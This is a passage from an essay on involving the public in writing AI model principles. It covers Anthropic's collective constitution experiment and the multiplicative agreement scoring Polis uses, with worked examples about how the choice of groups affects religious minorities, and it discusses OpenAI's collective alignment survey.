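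The experiment showed that a constitution written by amateurs did not ruin the model, which answers an objection engineers might raise. It also didn't require anyone to understand the network, since the researchers compared what the two models did. But both models were experimental, and Anthropic did not release the public's version as a product. When it introduced Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. That is a small change for so much voting, though it is more than anyone can yet attribute to the private meetings with religious groups. The new constitution of January 2026 replaced that list of principles.

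The vote was also shallow compared with earlier attempts to involve the public. The nine residents who judged genetic research in Cambridge spent about a hundred hours on one question and could cross-examine the experts, while a person who clicks on 34 sentences gives her first impressions. The researchers also looked for participants who were already somewhat familiar with AI, because people who weren't had tended to write off-topic statements in trial runs. This is understandable, but it excludes many of the people who encounter AI only when an institution uses it on them. For example, a random sample of a thousand Americans would include about one Amish person, whom the screening would probably have excluded.

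### Multiplying agreement

The researchers picked the winning statements using a score from Polis rather than a simple vote count. Polis groups participants who vote similarly, and in this experiment it found two groups. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees as (1 + A)/(2 + N), where N is the number of people in the group who voted on the statement and A is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from having too much influence. For example, if the only person who has voted disagrees, the estimate is one third, not zero. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups together to get the statement's score.

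Multiplication rewards statements that every group can live with. Imagine a town with 700 people of one religion and 300 of another, who vote on how an AI assistant should plan school events. Statement A is "Follow the main religion's holidays". Statement B is "Ask families which holidays they keep". Leaving out the small correction, the votes might come out like this:

| Statement | Agreement among the 700 | Agreement among the 300 | Agreement overall | Product |
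|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 72% | 0.27 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A wins a majority count, with 720 supporters to B's 650, but B wins under the product. With majority rule, the 300 could lose every vote, however strongly they felt, as long as the 700 stayed together. The product gives the 700 a reason to propose things that their neighbours can accept.

The method can put the majority at a disadvantage. A statement that only 52 per cent of each group liked would score just over 0.27 and beat A, which 72 per cent of the town supports. Someone from the larger group could fairly ask why a statement approved by 520 people should defeat one approved by 720. The answer depends on the subject. There is a strong case for requiring a minority's agreement when people decide whether it may keep its holidays, but not when they decide how long a chatbot's answers should be, where a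 simple count of supporters would do.

This kind of scoring also leaves gaps where guidance is most needed. In the 2023 experiment, the groups disagreed about a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences and about one that put individual liberty before collective welfare, so neither entered the constitution. But a user may still ask the model whether he has to get vaccinated for his neighbours' sake. If the public constitution doesn't cover the subject, the model's answer will depend on the rest of its training, which Anthropic controls. An overlapping consensus has the same limit, because it covers only what people agree about and leaves the rest to somebody with more power than the voters.

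(One statement that failed for lack of support anywhere was that the AI should be an ordained minister. Religious leaders can presumably relax about that for now.)

### Who draws the groups

The product protects a religious minority only if the minority is counted as a separate group. Suppose that twenty of the 700 people in the larger group are Sikhs, many of whom wear turbans. The town votes on statement C, which says that the assistant should tell people to uncover their heads for identity photographs. Eighty per cent of everyone else agrees, but only two of the Sikhs do. If the Sikhs are counted as part of the 700, agreement in that group is 78 per cent and C scores 0.62. If they are counted as a third group, C scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.064, which is lower than the 0.091 scored by a statement that only 45 per cent of each group supported.

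Polis groups people who vote alike across all the statements, so it would probably not have put twenty Sikhs in a separate group if they shared their neighbours' opinions about school events, spelling and traffic. The statement about turbans may be the only one on which they differ, and also the only one that matters to them. The method gives small groups real protection only when they disagree with others about many things.

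An organiser could instead ask people for their religion and group them by their answers. That would protect the Sikhs, but it would give twenty people something close to a veto. Few would object if they used it to keep their turbans, but another group of twenty could use it to block a statement that the assistant should help people who want to leave their religion. Both vetoes would count equally under this method, so there must also be a list of rights that no group may vote away, and that list has to be drawn up some other way.

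Whoever defines the groups can also change the result without changing any votes. If the 700 in the original town are counted as three denominations instead of one, and each votes as the 700 did, statement A scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.22, and statement B scores 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.18. Statement A now wins, and the majority keeps its holidays, because the majority is counted three times. Politicians have long used the boundaries of electoral districts in the same way. In a vote on AI, the developer normally runs the software, so an outsider should fix the groups before anyone votes and publish the scores under one or two other divisions to show how much the choice mattered.

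### OpenAI's survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people in different countries on questions where values conflict. Participants ranked several possible answers to the same request and explained their preferences, rather than writing rules. This method is practical because most people find it easier to judge an answer than to draft a principle. Two people who both support "respect for religion" may also discover, when they judge a joke about a prophet, that they mean different things by it.

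OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. Researchers had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and turned the participants' disagreements with that ranking into proposed changes. OpenAI reported that participants agreed with the Spec more often than not. It adopted some of the proposals, mostly as clarifications, put off others and rejected a few. For example, many participants were willing to let the model write political messages tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale.

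That refusal may well have been right, but it shows that the public advised and the company decided. OpenAI did say which proposals it had not adopted and why, and it released the data. This was the better part of the exercise, and it resembles the adopt-or-explain rule that the President's Commission wanted for gene splicing. Outside researchers can reanalyse the rankings and argue that the company misread them, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with a rabbi's remarks over dinner in San Francisco.

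Having a model interpret the Spec adds another uncertainty. If the model ranks a mocking answer about a saint above a polite one, the fault may be in the Spec or in the model's reading of it. Nobody can inspect that reading directly, so the researchers have to check a sample by hand. They could ask ten people who know the Spec well to rank two hundred of the same answers, then count how often the model disagrees with most of the people.

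A developer can learn very little about small religions from a survey of this size. A random sample of a thousand of the world's people would include about three Sikhs, two Jews and perhaps one Bahá'í. Leaders' meetings can represent small religions better, and the Sikh Coalition took part in New York alongside churches many times its size. But these meetings reveal less about what ordinary Sikhs think, particularly those who disagree with the Coalition. To hear from ordinary members of small religions, a developer could recruit two hundred people from each of a dozen traditions and two hundred with none, keep their names from their leaders, and publish each group's rankings separately. At an hour per person, this would take 2,600 hours of volunteers' time. The developer could then no longer claim to be unaware of disagreements between, for example, Sikhs and Baptists, but it would still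 have to decide what to do about them.
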